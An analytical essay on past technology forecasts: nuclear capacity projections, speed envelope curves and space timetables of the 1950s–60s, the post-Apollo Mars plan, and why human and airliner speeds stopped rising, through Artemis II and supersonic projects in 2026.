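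Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 depended heavily on the mood of the time. The 1962 forecast was 40 GW. It rose to 95 GW in 1966, 145 GW in 1967 and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. The country had about 50 GW at the start of 1979. The 1962 forecast, made before the boom in reactor orders, was much closer than the 1974 forecast, made with far more information. The magazine Resources, looking back on 1967, noted that the AEC had consistently raised its projections while utilities planned 30 new plants in less than ten months. Forecasters seem to have treated a few years of exceptional orders as evidence about the following decades.

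After 1980 forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too little nuclear power. The IAEA Bulletin (1989) charted a series of lowered projections. By 2000 the International Energy Agency expected world capacity to fall to 323 GW in 2020. The World Nuclear Association points out that this was 22 per cent below the actual figure, which was 415 GW by the agency's count. A forecast by the Association's predecessor was within 1 per cent. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* shows that capacity barely changed, from 365 GW at the end of 2004 to 368 GW at the end of 2016. Because other sources kept growing, the nuclear share of the world's electricity halved, from 17.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.8 per cent in 2025, according to Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*.

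### Slower demand and dearer reactors

In 1972 Larson expected American electricity demand to at least triple in twenty years, with nuclear plants supplying about half. Nuclear output in 1992 would then have been 1.5 times everything the country generated in 1972. Total generation in 1993 was only about 1.7 times the 1972 level, and Gielecki and Hewlett put the nuclear share at 21 per cent, so nuclear output was about 0.36 times the 1972 total. The forecast was roughly four times too high. Slower growth in demand accounts for a factor of about 1.8 of this error, and the smaller nuclear share for a factor of about 2.4.

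This probably understates the effect of demand. Nuclear plants supplied about 3 per cent of American electricity in 1972, so they could gain a large share only if utilities built many more. Once demand slowed, utilities had little need for new plants of any kind.

The other problem was the cost of construction. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm calculated that a nuclear plant would save about $70 a year in fuel per kilowatt of capacity, compared with burning oil. They thought three or four years of savings would cover the widest possible difference in building costs, implying a difference of at most about $280 per kilowatt. But the 75 reactors that American utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates after adjusting for inflation.

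Manufacturers usually make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but American reactors mostly became more expensive. Utilities ordered reactors much larger than any then running, so builders started on each new size before they had learned the faults of the last. Nearly every plant had its own design, and regulators changed the requirements during construction. Delays added interest, at the very high rates of the late 1970s. The early prices had also been misleadingly low, because Westinghouse and General Electric sold some plants at a fixed price and absorbed large unexpected costs.

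The finished plants also produced less electricity than planned. Goodman and Krymm had assumed that a plant would produce 65 to 70 per cent of its maximum possible output. Gielecki and Hewlett show that the American average exceeded 60 per cent in only two years between 1973 and 1987. It later improved greatly, but too late to make the forecasts accurate.

Both Kusko and the IAEA's forecasters gave gas turbines a minor role, mainly to cover peaks in demand. From the 1990s many utilities chose gas plants that also use a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam, and gas now supplies about 40 per cent of American electricity. This fits the claim that focusing on an era's defining technology, here nuclear power, makes forecasters overlook others. But gas also looked scarce and expensive in 1975, which alone would have been a good reason to expect little from it.

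### Did regulation stop a sound trend?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the forecasts were reasonable and that politics kept them from coming true. Krymm and Charpentier argued this in 1980, after worldwide orders had dropped from 52 reactors in 1974 to 9 in 1978. They saw no economic explanation for the drop, since nuclear plants were still cheaper to run than oil-fired plants and, in most industrial countries, than coal-fired ones. They blamed "human and political factors" that made every stage of a nuclear project uncertain.

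Reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, which rules out the simplest version of this argument, that the accident killed the industry. American utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident did make things worse. New safety rules forced some plants to shut down and others to replace equipment, although corrosion and bad management also kept reactors idle in those years. Regulation may still have contributed to the earlier fall in orders, because it had been tightening since the early 1970s. Krymm and Charpentier attributed much of the rise in construction costs to stricter environmental standards.

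France offers a better test. In 1974 its government committed the country to nuclear power with almost no parliamentary debate. One state-owned utility ordered long series of nearly identical reactors, and opponents had few ways to delay them. Goodman and Krymm had named France and Japan as places where utilities might build nuclear plants on cost grounds alone. Nuclear power supplied 10 per cent of French electricity in 1977–78 and about three-quarters by 2000. So the advocates have a good point that a rich country could build reactors quickly and rely on them, and that American costs were not inevitable. South Korea even lowered its construction costs by repeating a standard design.

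But France also fell far short of its own forecast. Its planners in 1974 envisaged about 170 reactors by 2000, and it had 59. French construction costs rose too, though much less than American ones. The last reactors of the series cost 25% to 100% more per unit of capacity than the first, depending on the plant. France lost much of its advantage when it stopped building reactors. It began building its next one, at Flamanville, in 2007 and connected it to the grid in 2024 at about four times the original budget.

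A rough calculation shows how much of the forecasts' error politics could explain. Nuclear plants supplied about 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2000. If every country had matched the French share, the world would have needed about 1,700 GW of nuclear capacity, nearly five times what it had but less than half of the IAEA's 3,600 GW. Cheap nuclear electricity might have encouraged people to use more, which would raise the figure somewhat. Even so, different policies could have greatly reduced the error but not eliminated it, and it's hard to imagine every country copying France.

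### People who doubted the forecasts

Some of the best-informed people were sceptical from the start. In 1953 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wrote a memo contrasting reactors on paper, which were small, cheap, light and quick to build, with reactors under construction, which were behind schedule, very expensive, heavy and complicated. His scepticism came from knowing what building a reactor involved, not from opposition to nuclear power. The submarines he delivered were its greatest success outside power stations.

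Few forecasters dissented about energy demand, but those who did were more accurate than the official forecasters. A comparison of old forecasts of American energy use, in an article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, shows that most were far too high because forecasters extended the growth of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The only forecast that came close to the actual figure was meant to show that the country could run on renewable energy, not to predict demand. An advocate who wanted low demand came closer than forecasters who tried to be realistic, perhaps partly by luck.

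Larson also deserves some credit for acknowledging in 1972 that his projections assumed demand would keep growing as before and no major new source of energy would appear within twenty years. He had no strong confidence in either assumption. He listed better insulation and more efficient transport among the things that might slow demand, and he correctly doubted that fusion would produce competitive electricity before 2000. But he concluded that efficiency could at best slow the growth, and he still expected breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, to be taking a major part of the market by 1992, a year when American utilities had none in commercial service.

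## Case histories: speed curves and space forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

The nuclear forecasters had extrapolated from a boom in reactor orders that lasted only a few years, but forecasters of speed had a much longer record. The top speed of human travel had been rising since the first railways, and each time one kind of vehicle neared its limit, a faster kind appeared. Their early forecasts about space were unusual in being too cautious, sometimes by decades. Many people concluded that forecasters should be bolder. By 1961 Stine expected near-infinite speeds within about twenty years, and in 1969 NASA had plans to send astronauts to Mars in 1981.

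### How forecasters drew the speed curve

To make a speed curve, the forecaster first plots the top speed of one kind of vehicle at each date. The points usually form an S-curve, since designers improve a new machine quickly and then run into its practical limits. Stine's figures for trains go from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. The forecaster then plots the next kind of vehicle on the same graph. Aeroplanes began at 30 mph in 1903, much slower than a fast train, and reached 500 mph in the late 1930s. Finally, the forecaster draws one line, called an envelope curve, over the tops of all the S-curves. It can keep rising after every S-curve beneath it has flattened.

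Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains the S-curves by a series of barriers. Inventors may struggle for decades with one problem, such as the lack of a strong enough material or a light enough engine. Once someone solves it, research brings large improvements for a while, then smaller ones as engineers use up the easy changes, until they reach the next barrier. The kind of barrier can also change. Novick and Pardee (1969), in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting*, a RAND Corporation paper, observe that engines may limit aircraft at one speed and the need for heat-resistant materials may limit them at a higher one.

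The table uses Stine's speeds. The growth rates are calculated from them, taking "the late 1930s" as 1938 and twice the speed of sound as 1,300 mph.

| Date | Fastest vehicle with people aboard | Speed (mph) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | – |
| 1800 | Sailing ship | 40 | under 0.01% |
| 1905 | Steam train | 128 | 1.1% |
| 1938 | Aeroplane | 500 | 4.2% |
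| 1952 | Rocket plane | 1,300 | 7% |
| 1961 | Spacecraft | 17,500 | 33% |

The growth rate rises in every row, so Stine was right that speed had been growing faster than exponentially. But the 33 per cent figure comes from a single changeover, from rocket planes to spacecraft, which is weak evidence for a trend.

Some of the older figures are also doubtful. Toffler writes in *The Fantastic Spurt in Technology*, an adapted extract from his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, that the great sailing ships of the 1820s moved at less than half the 13 mph of an early locomotive. Stine's figure for 1800 is 40 mph, about six times as fast. Stine may have wanted the best speed any ship ever reached and Toffler an ordinary one, but 40 mph seems very fast for any sailing ship.

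### The Air Force's successful forecast

In 1953 members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve like this one. According to Stine, they used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 17,500 mph, late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959.

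This was a remarkable forecast for 1953, because few scientists or engineers outside rocketry took human space travel seriously until later in the decade. Salter's *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes* (1952) was probably the first serious treatment of the problems of human space travel in American academic engineering.

The forecast's success may not be due entirely to the curve. Stine described the forecast eight years later, when the outcome was known. The officers had drawn the curve to persuade the Air Force to start working on spaceflight, so a date in the near future suited them. They also had hardware to go by. An American two-stage rocket had reached about 5,000 mph in 1949, and orbital speed was only three and a half times that.

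Sputnik also carried no people. Once rockets appear, Stine's own curve splits into one branch for vehicles with people aboard and another for those without. If the officers had people in mind, their forecast was three and a half years too early, which would still be good but less uncanny.

### Space timetables that were too slow

Most published forecasts of the period were far less accurate and too cautious. Judith Merril, the science-fiction editor who reprinted Stine's essay, doubted that even a hundred people in August 1957 rationally expected to see someone land on the Moon in their lifetimes. She collected several timetables that appeared after Sputnik.

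| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | Space station | First people on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look*, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 | – | 1990s |
| Stine, after Sputnik | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by the end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| **What happened** | April 1961 | 1971 | July 1969 |

*Look* magazine pooled expert opinion for both forecasts, and in two years its sources moved their predicted date for the Moon landing about 25 years earlier. The later timetable was very accurate on the big events but still placed the small ones a little too late. It put the Echo communications satellite in 1963, but NASA launched it eight months after the article appeared. It expected a Soviet probe to Venus in early 1962, but the Soviet Union sent one a year earlier.

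The Moon date owes less to good forecasting than it appears to. *Look* published it more than a year before President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing by the end of the decade, and that commitment did a lot to make the date come true. Nobody could have predicted the commitment from a graph of vehicle speeds. Levitt and the magazine's experts of 1958 may have made sensible estimates of how long a Moon landing would take at ordinary levels of spending.

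People at the time concluded instead that forecasts had been too conservative. Merril wrote that even after Sputnik "our best hopes were slower than our best performance". Stine's own forecasts had been too slow, and he had put the first person in orbit six years too late. In his 1961 essay he complained that laymen expect progress to level off and that scientists expect it to continue at a constant slope. He added that science-fiction writers, himself included, had used an ordinary exponential, which put spaceflight around 1975 and a Moon landing around the turn of the century. He judged all of them too conservative and decided to follow the curve wherever it went.

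Forecasters had underestimated how soon governments would pay for machines that engineers already knew how to design. The reaction, understandably, was to assume that new forecasts would also be too cautious, but the earlier error gave no reason to expect machines that nobody knew how to design.

### What the curves predicted

Even a plain exponential gives startling results. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph in May 1969, which is 826 times the 30 mph of 1903. Speed therefore grew by about 10.7 per cent a year over those 66 years. At that rate, it would reach roughly 8 million mph in 2026, fast enough to cover the distance to the Moon in under two minutes.

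The forecast depends heavily on the starting point. The Wright brothers' aeroplane wasn't the fastest vehicle of 1903, so it doesn't belong on an envelope curve. Starting instead from Stine's 128 mph train of 1905 lowers the annual growth rate only slightly, to 8.6 per cent, but over 57 years that cuts the forecast for 2026 by two-thirds, to about 2.7 million mph. Both forecasts are far too high, because the record has barely changed since 1969.

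Stine's forecast was much more extreme, because he thought the growth rate itself would go on rising. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 1982 has the form

speed = C ÷ (1982 − year)^p

where C and p are constants that the forecaster chooses to fit the data. To pass through 30 mph in 1903 and 17,500 mph in 1961, p has to be about 4.8. The growth rate in any year is then p divided by the number of years left, so it comes to 6 per cent in 1903, 23 per cent in 1961 and 37 per cent in 1969.

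This curve gives about 175,000 mph for 1969, seven times the speed that Apollo 10 reached. It was badly wrong within eight years, even though those years saw the most intense effort in the history of spaceflight. By 1980 it passes the speed of light, which no vehicle can reach according to relativity. Even an ordinary exponential through the same two points would have given 42,000 mph for 1969, 70 per cent too high.

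In 1961 a physicist could have made a much better forecast without any curve. The speed needed to escape the Earth is the square root of two, or about 1.41, times the speed of a low orbit, and a spacecraft falling back from the Moon arrives at very nearly escape speed. Multiplying the low-orbit speed of 17,500 mph by 1.41 gives about 24,700 mph, almost exactly the speed the Apollo crews later reached. Anyone who expected a Moon landing by 1969 could therefore have calculated that year's speed record, and had good reason to expect the next increase to be small, because going much faster would require a journey to somewhere farther away.

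Stine noticed a weakness in his method. He wrote that a trend curve may be accurate about what to expect but gives no idea how it will happen, and he admitted that he couldn't say how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. He concluded from his graph of train and aeroplane speeds that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way, probably within a few years, and suggested that it might be an anti-gravity machine.

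Stine also criticised writers who let one factor advance while everything else stood still. This was fair, and it should have led him to ask what might hold speed back. But he looked only at other rising curves, such as energy and population, and took them as confirmation. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, called the speed extrapolation deeply flawed but credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. Stine had suggested that by 1970 computers might have four billion circuits, his figure for the human brain. The figure was guesswork, and the date was far too early.

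### The case for trusting the envelope

Envelope curves had serious defenders, including Ayres, who cites his own earlier defence of the method in *Turning point* (2006). He also restates the main argument for expecting a trend to continue, which is that economies have inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them.

Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace advisory group, applies the same idea to technology. The method assumes that development builds up a kind of inertia, and that a new system takes over before engineers have exhausted the old one. The envelope therefore avoids the mistake of forecasting from a single technology. A forecaster in 1940 who looked only at propeller aircraft would have expected speed to level off at around 500 mph, just before jets and rockets arrived.

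This is a good argument for continuing an envelope curve for a while when a successor is already in sight. Inertia can explain why people keep looking for a faster vehicle, but not why one should be possible. In 1953 rockets were in sight, and the Air Force's forecast worked. In 1961 the only successor to the rocket that Stine had was one he deduced from the curve.

Ayres later came to a similar view. By 2006 he no longer assumed that exponential economic growth would continue until 2100, because several of its causes, such as more efficient use of energy, seemed to be running out. He was writing about economies, not vehicles, but he had changed his method as well as his conclusion and was now examining the causes of the trend one at a time.

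Two charts in Hetman's survey show how much a speed forecast depends on which vehicles the forecaster plots. One covers vehicles of every kind, from express trains through aircraft, missiles and nuclear rockets to interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000. The other covers only American combat aircraft and includes an S-curve that levels off towards a "natural limit" of 17,400 mph, the speed at which an aircraft would be in orbit.

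Even the ceiling was much too high, since no combat aircraft has come anywhere near it. The laws of physics set the highest possible speed, but cost and usefulness can stop progress long before that. The nuclear forecasters had made a similar mistake when they allowed for a slowdown but set the final level ten times too high.

Hetman also had doubts about envelope curves. He reported that most authors thought them particularly suitable for technological forecasting and that some hoped to detect breakthroughs with them. But the literature had been repeating the same examples for ten years, which made him wonder how much progress the method had made. He also expected an envelope to flatten into an S-curve eventually, though this is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know when that will happen.

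Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study, criticized engineers and scientists for forecasting too cautiously. He wrote that whenever someone compares old predictions of aircraft speed, engine power or radar range with what followed, they turn out to be "a conservative lot". He attributed this to the problems immediately in front of them, which look so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier ahead and draw a curve that flattens like the population of an animal species filling its habitat.

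Clauser was describing a real mistake. It fits the timetables of 1957 and 1958 very well, and Stine gave another example, in which scientists in 1930 expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000. Enrico Fermi's team achieved one in 1942. Specialists know the unsolved problems in their field but not yet the solutions, so it makes sense that they would tend to underestimate progress while it is fast.

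But Clauser gave no figures to support his "invariably", and he took his examples from aviation and radar, two fields that had just had thirty exceptional years. Forecasts about atomic aircraft erred in the opposite direction. His reasoning was also flawed, because forecasters who predict a ceiling too early are wrong every time until it arrives, and their errors don't show that it never will. An engineer who took Clauser's advice in 1967 and raised every estimate of future speed would have made those estimates worse.

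### *Future Shock* and the impression of acceleration

The speed curve reached its largest audience through *Future Shock*. Toffler traced it from camel caravans at 8 mph in 6000 BC to chariots at 20 mph and steam locomotives at 100 mph in the 1880s. By 1938 aeroplanes were exceeding 400 mph, and by the 1960s astronauts were circling the Earth at 18,000 mph. He wrote that on a graph the progress of the past generation would "leap vertically off the page".

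Toffler offered the curve as one of many signs that change in general was accelerating, and unlike Stine, he didn't use it to predict any particular speed. He explained the acceleration by arguing that technology feeds on itself. An idea leads to a practical use, the use spreads through society, and the new machines then help people have further ideas. He thought each step was getting shorter. Refrigerators took more than thirty years to go from introduction to peak production, whereas television became a huge business within a few years of leaving the laboratory.

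The explanation is reasonable for inventions as a whole but has little to do with speed. Better machines can help engineers design a faster vehicle, but they don't make that vehicle easier to fuel or give anyone a reason to ride in it.

In Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), the futurist Andrew Curry makes the simpler objection that Toffler compared the average speed of ordinary travellers on long camel journeys with a spacecraft speed that only a few dozen people had experienced. Readers in 1970 could have noticed the mismatch. A speed curve for ordinary passengers would have ended with jet airliners at about 600 mph. Curry also thinks Toffler mistook the steepest part of an S-curve for a new normal, an error he considers common among writers on exponential change.

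The anthropologist David Graeber went further in an essay that Reynolds (2012), in *the great slow down*, quotes at length. Graeber suspected that innovation was already slowing in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the space race hid the slowdown by giving everyone the impression of remarkable advances. His suggestion comes close to the critics' claim that a prominent technology distorts forecasts, and it is plausible because Toffler's most dramatic numbers come from one government programme. But the passage supports it mainly with trends that levelled off around 1970, such as the number of scientific papers, and these trends can't show what was happening in 1960 or why people believed what they did.

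### Moon bases and Mars by the 1980s

Forecasts of settlements in space began before anyone had been there. Sullivan describes a drawing of life on the Moon from a 1959 report on colonisation by the Martin Company, an American aerospace firm. In it, a couple dine inside a transparent dome overlooking a swimming pool, a fountain, a lake, a zoo and a golf area. Stine's article reproduced the drawing as proof that private industry had become more imaginative than science fiction. Neither the report nor the article gave a date for the settlement, so the forecast can't yet be shown to be wrong.

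NASA's planners did give dates. Shortly before Apollo 11 flew, they were drawing up a programme that included a lunar base by 1976 and preparations for a human mission to Mars as early as the 1980s. NASA now describes that programme as optimistic. The planners submitted it to a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, which President Nixon had asked for advice on what should follow Apollo. The committee reported on 15 September 1969, eight weeks after the first Moon landing.

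Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) recommended a Mars landing before the end of the century as a long-range goal. It judged that NASA could do it within 15 years, and that a launch was achievable as early as 1981. The group laid out several programmes at different prices:

- The most ambitious one it considered affordable would launch a Mars mission in the mid-1980s. It included a station in lunar orbit, a base on the Moon's surface and a 50-person base in Earth orbit, and NASA's budget would rise from $4 billion a year to between $8 billion and $10 billion in 1980.
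- A slower programme would launch the Mars mission in 1986, with spending peaking at nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s.
- A third was the same but postponed the decision about Mars.
- The cheapest, at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, would end human spaceflight once the remaining Apollo hardware had flown.

A reusable shuttle would carry passengers and freight to orbit like an airliner, and nuclear-powered rockets would take them on from there. The first space station and the shuttle could be ready in 1977.

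The plan was more careful than its reputation suggests. The group called Mars a goal, not a commitment, rejected an even faster programme as unaffordable, and left the choice of pace to the President. The plan's dates depended on money, but the group's only evidence for the Mars schedule was success so far. It argued from Apollo to Mars on the ground that "what seemed impossible yesterday has become today's accomplishment", which repeated the lesson of the slow timetables in an official document.

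Three months earlier, Novick and Pardee had complained that forecasts often left unclear which stage of development they referred to. The stages they listed ranged from analysis showing only that an idea breaks no known physical law, through full-scale tests and production, to commercial profit. The Mars schedule was a forecast of when NASA could be ready if someone paid for it, but many readers probably took it as a forecast of when people would go. Novick and Pardee also found that forecasters seldom stated how uncertain they were, and recommended giving high, middle and low estimates.

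The committee had seen signs that its plan would not be funded. Its report shows that NASA's spending had fallen from almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion, and its workforce from 420,000 people to 190,000, before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. The report also noted that the United States had won the race with the Soviet Union for the time being, and that public frustration over Soviet achievements, an important reason for the Apollo decision, had gone. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the Apollo missions, describes the Nixon administration as economy-minded and in no hurry to take a position on space. Of the major new vehicles in the plan, the government approved only the shuttle, which first flew in 1981, the year NASA had tentatively scheduled for a Mars mission.

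The same report was much more accurate about uncrewed satellites. It forecast that they would provide worldwide navigation, weather prediction, pollution monitoring and surveys of crops and water, and all of these became routine. The committee had observed that astronauts attracted most of the public's interest, while satellites were already doing useful work. Both were part of the decade's defining technology, but the forecasts failed for crewed flight, which people found more exciting.

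## Measured outcomes: why human travel speed stopped rising

Nobody has travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10 on their way back from the Moon in May 1969. Jet aircraft stopped getting faster in 1976, and there have been no supersonic passenger flights since 2003. Forecasters had plotted all these vehicles on one graph, but the gains in speed ended for different reasons.

| Series | Record | Date | Situation in late 2026 |
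|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest people | Apollo 10, 24,791 mph | May 1969 | Artemis II came within 130 mph in April 2026 |
| Fastest jet aircraft | SR-71, 2,193 mph | July 1976 | Unbeaten |
| Fastest airliner | Concorde, about 1,350 mph | In service 1976–2003 | Airliners cruise at less than half this speed |

The change was most abrupt for jets. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the official record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965. The SR-71's 1976 record was only about 120 mph above the 1965 record. If the pace of 1956 to 1965 had continued, the record would now be about 10,000 mph.

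### Artemis II and the Mach number

In April 2026 the four astronauts of NASA's Artemis II mission flew around the Moon and reached 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them. Felton recounts in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records* that before the flight they seemed likely to break the speed record too. NASA officials put their top speed at 24,664 mph, 127 mph short of the record.

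The mission's pilot, Victor Glover, told reporters that the capsule's screens had shown Mach 38.89. Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield* (2026) gave this as 29,839 mph, much higher than NASA's figure of 24,664 mph. That would have beaten Apollo 10 by about 5,000 mph, but it looks like a conversion error. A Mach number is a speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Dividing 29,839 by 38.89 gives 767 mph, the speed of sound at ground level, but sound travels more slowly in the cold air where the capsule was, as collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) points out. Dividing NASA's figure by 38.89 gives 634 mph, which is about right for air fifty miles up.

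NASA doesn't seem to have published a correction, but its engineers' first assessment was that the Artemis II capsule entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed (NASA, 2026). The prediction was 24,661 mph, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). In June, collectSPACE still gave the speed as 24,664 mph and treated Apollo 10 as the record holder.

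There are two figures for Apollo 10's top speed. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives one of them, 24,816 mph, measured at an altitude of 75.7 miles. Artemis II was slower than either figure.

### Why lunar crews all return at about the same speed

Two missions 57 years apart, in different spacecraft, came back at speeds that differed by half a per cent. Both crews were falling, so they arrived at very nearly escape velocity. How near depends on where the fall begins. If a capsule starts almost at rest at a distance D from the Earth's centre, it reaches a smaller distance R at

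arrival speed = escape velocity × √(1 − R/D)

Re-entry begins about 76 miles up, where R is about 4,040 miles and escape velocity is about 24,800 mph. For Artemis II, D was about 257,000 miles, so the square root is 0.992 and the arrival speed is about 24,600 mph. Starting from infinitely far away would add only about 200 mph, so the mission's record distance barely increased its speed.

Earth's gravity supplies most of the speed at which a crew returns from the Moon. Orion, the Artemis capsule, made its last major engine firing on 2 April, the day after launch. The burn added about 870 mph and sent the crew towards the Moon on a path that curved back to Earth by itself. NASA, quoted by New Space Economy, said the burn "essentially doubles as Orion's deorbit burn". A crew can fire an engine to shorten the trip home, but this increases the arrival speed only slightly.

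A crew could beat the record without going beyond the Moon by burning extra fuel just for speed, but the amount needed soon becomes impractical. Good chemical engines expel exhaust at roughly 10,000 mph, so every additional 10,000 mph of speed multiplies the ratio of launch mass to final mass by about 2.7. An additional 100,000 mph would multiply it by about 22,000.

The crew also has to survive slowing down. The University of Queensland's *Artemis II re-entry explained* notes that a capsule that simply plunges into the atmosphere can subject its contents to up to 100 times normal gravity. This is acceptable for samples of asteroid dust, but crewed capsules have to generate some lift to slow down more gradually.

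Uncrewed machines have gone much faster. According to Felton, NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024, 17 times the human record. It reached that speed by falling towards the Sun. So physics doesn't prevent people from exceeding 25,000 mph, but they have had no reason to go anywhere that would require it.

### The cost of speed in the air

An aircraft has to push through air for the whole trip, so it keeps paying for its speed. In 1950 the Fiat engineer Giuseppe Gabrielli and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman tried to measure the price. Gabrielli and von Karman (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, collected the weight, engine power and top speed of ships, trains, cars, aircraft and even racehorses. For each one they calculated

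e = power ÷ (weight × speed)

The quantity e is the pull a vehicle needs per pound of its weight, and it is proportional to the energy needed to move a ton one mile. An American freight train at 60 mph had an e of about 0.0025, so a pull of 5 lb moved a ton. A truck at that speed had an e of 0.04, and a good airliner at 200 to 300 mph had an e of 0.08.

In Gabrielli and von Karman's plot of the best single vehicles at every speed, the lowest values of e, the energy used per ton per mile, rose roughly in proportion to speed. Power per ton is e multiplied by speed, so it rises with the square of speed. Going ten times as fast takes at least ten times the energy per mile and a hundred times the power per ton, even for a traveler who always switches to the most suitable vehicle.

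Any one kind of vehicle eventually needs far more power to go faster. Merchant ships of 1950 needed about 6 per cent more power for 1 per cent more speed, because of the waves they made. The power aircraft needed rose steeply between 500 and 600 mph, as they approached the speed of sound. Swept-back wings could delay the increase but not remove it.

Airliners had recently become faster while using less energy to carry a ton over a mile. This energy use fell between the DC-3, which flew at about 200 mph, and the Constellation and DC-6, which flew at about 360 mph, because aerodynamics improved and airliners flew higher. The most efficient speed was around 320 mph. A forecaster who extended the airliner's speed curve in 1950 was extending a period in which airliners could fly faster and use less energy, and Gabrielli and von Karman's data showed that this period was nearly over.

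They called their conclusions tentative, and their line isn't a law of nature. It describes level travel, and they knew of a way around it. A proposed rocket would leave most of the atmosphere and glide 3,000 miles at an average of 4,500 mph, with an e of about 0.2, which was excellent for that speed. But it would weigh 96,000 lb at launch and 19,000 lb on arrival, because four-fifths of its launch weight was propellant, which left very little room for passengers.

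Heat is a separate problem. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop at its nose heats up according to

nose temperature = air temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where M is the Mach number and both temperatures count from absolute zero. The normal air temperature at 60,000 feet is −70°F. At Concorde's Mach 2.04 the formula gives about 255°F, which its aluminium structure could just tolerate. At the SR-71's Mach 3.3 it gives about 780°F, and the SR-71 had to be made mostly of titanium. At Mach 6 it would be about 2,700°F.

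### Supersonic airliners on order and in service

Airlines and manufacturers in the 1960s expected passengers to fly supersonic. In *Slowdown*, a paper on the decline of innovation in aviation, Ammous (2017) reports that airlines had placed 122 orders for Boeing's planned 2707 by 1969 and more than 100 for the British-French Concorde. Boeing gave its slower 747 an upper deck because it assumed the plane would carry cargo once passengers moved to supersonic aircraft.

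Boeing never completed a 2707, and the Soviet Tu-144 stopped carrying passengers after 55 flights. Fourteen Concordes entered service, seven each with British Airways and Air France, but airlines had ordered at least seven times that many. Boeing built more than 1,500 of the 747. Orders are better evidence of expectations than a magazine article because they came from the companies that would have to fill the seats, though they aren't quite forecasts, since airlines could and did cancel them.

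The sonic boom shrank the market before any supersonic airliner entered service. A supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave along the ground while it flies supersonically, so everyone under the route hears it. In *The Supersonic Transport*, a study for the US Congress, Chatham and Huddle (1971) described a tacit understanding that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over oceans, which removed part of its economic advantage. They also noted that it would use so much fuel that it would need to be large to be profitable. Congress stopped funding the American project that year. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after surveys of public opinion about the noise. Oil prices rose steeply soon afterwards.

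Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the last. Concorde cut the flight between London and New York from about seven hours to three and a half. If getting to the airport, queuing and travelling on at the other end take four hours, the whole journey falls from 11 hours to 7.5, or by about a third. Doubling the speed again would save another hour and three-quarters, and the next doubling less than an hour. Even at Stine's near-infinite speed, the journey would still take about four hours.

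Ammous compared airline timetables from 1969–72 with those of 2017 for the ten busiest American routes and found that flights on every route took longer in 2017, by about 18 per cent on average. Chicago to New York went from 102 minutes to 121. He attributes this partly to crowded airports, where aircraft spend longer taxiing, and partly to airlines telling pilots to fly at speeds that save fuel.

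### Supersonic flight in 2025 and 2026

No supersonic airliner is in service, though more is happening than at any time since Concorde retired. The American company Boom Supersonic flew its small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound in early 2025. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit, which the government wants by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA has been testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

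Boom's airliner, Overture, exists only as a design and a set of engine parts. The company first ran the prototype core of its engine in November 2026 (Aviation Week, *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype*, 2026). It plans to use the same core in turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, and Kardoudi (*Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026) expects the data centres to get it first. In October, United Airlines chief executive Scott Kirby predicted that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Overture is designed to fly at Mach 1.7, so even if everything goes well, its passengers in the 2030s will travel more slowly than Concorde's did in 1976.

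### Did regulation and lost ambition stop the trend?

Ammous blames the failure of supersonic travel on government control of the industry, not on poor economics. He thinks rich and busy people would pay thousands of dollars to save four hours, and points out that Virgin offered to buy the whole Concorde fleet when it retired, but the British and French governments refused to consider it. He argues that this control let noise campaigners stop the technology through politics, whereas companies in a free market would have worked on making it quieter. He contrasts supersonic travel with cars, which many competing companies build and which keep getting faster.

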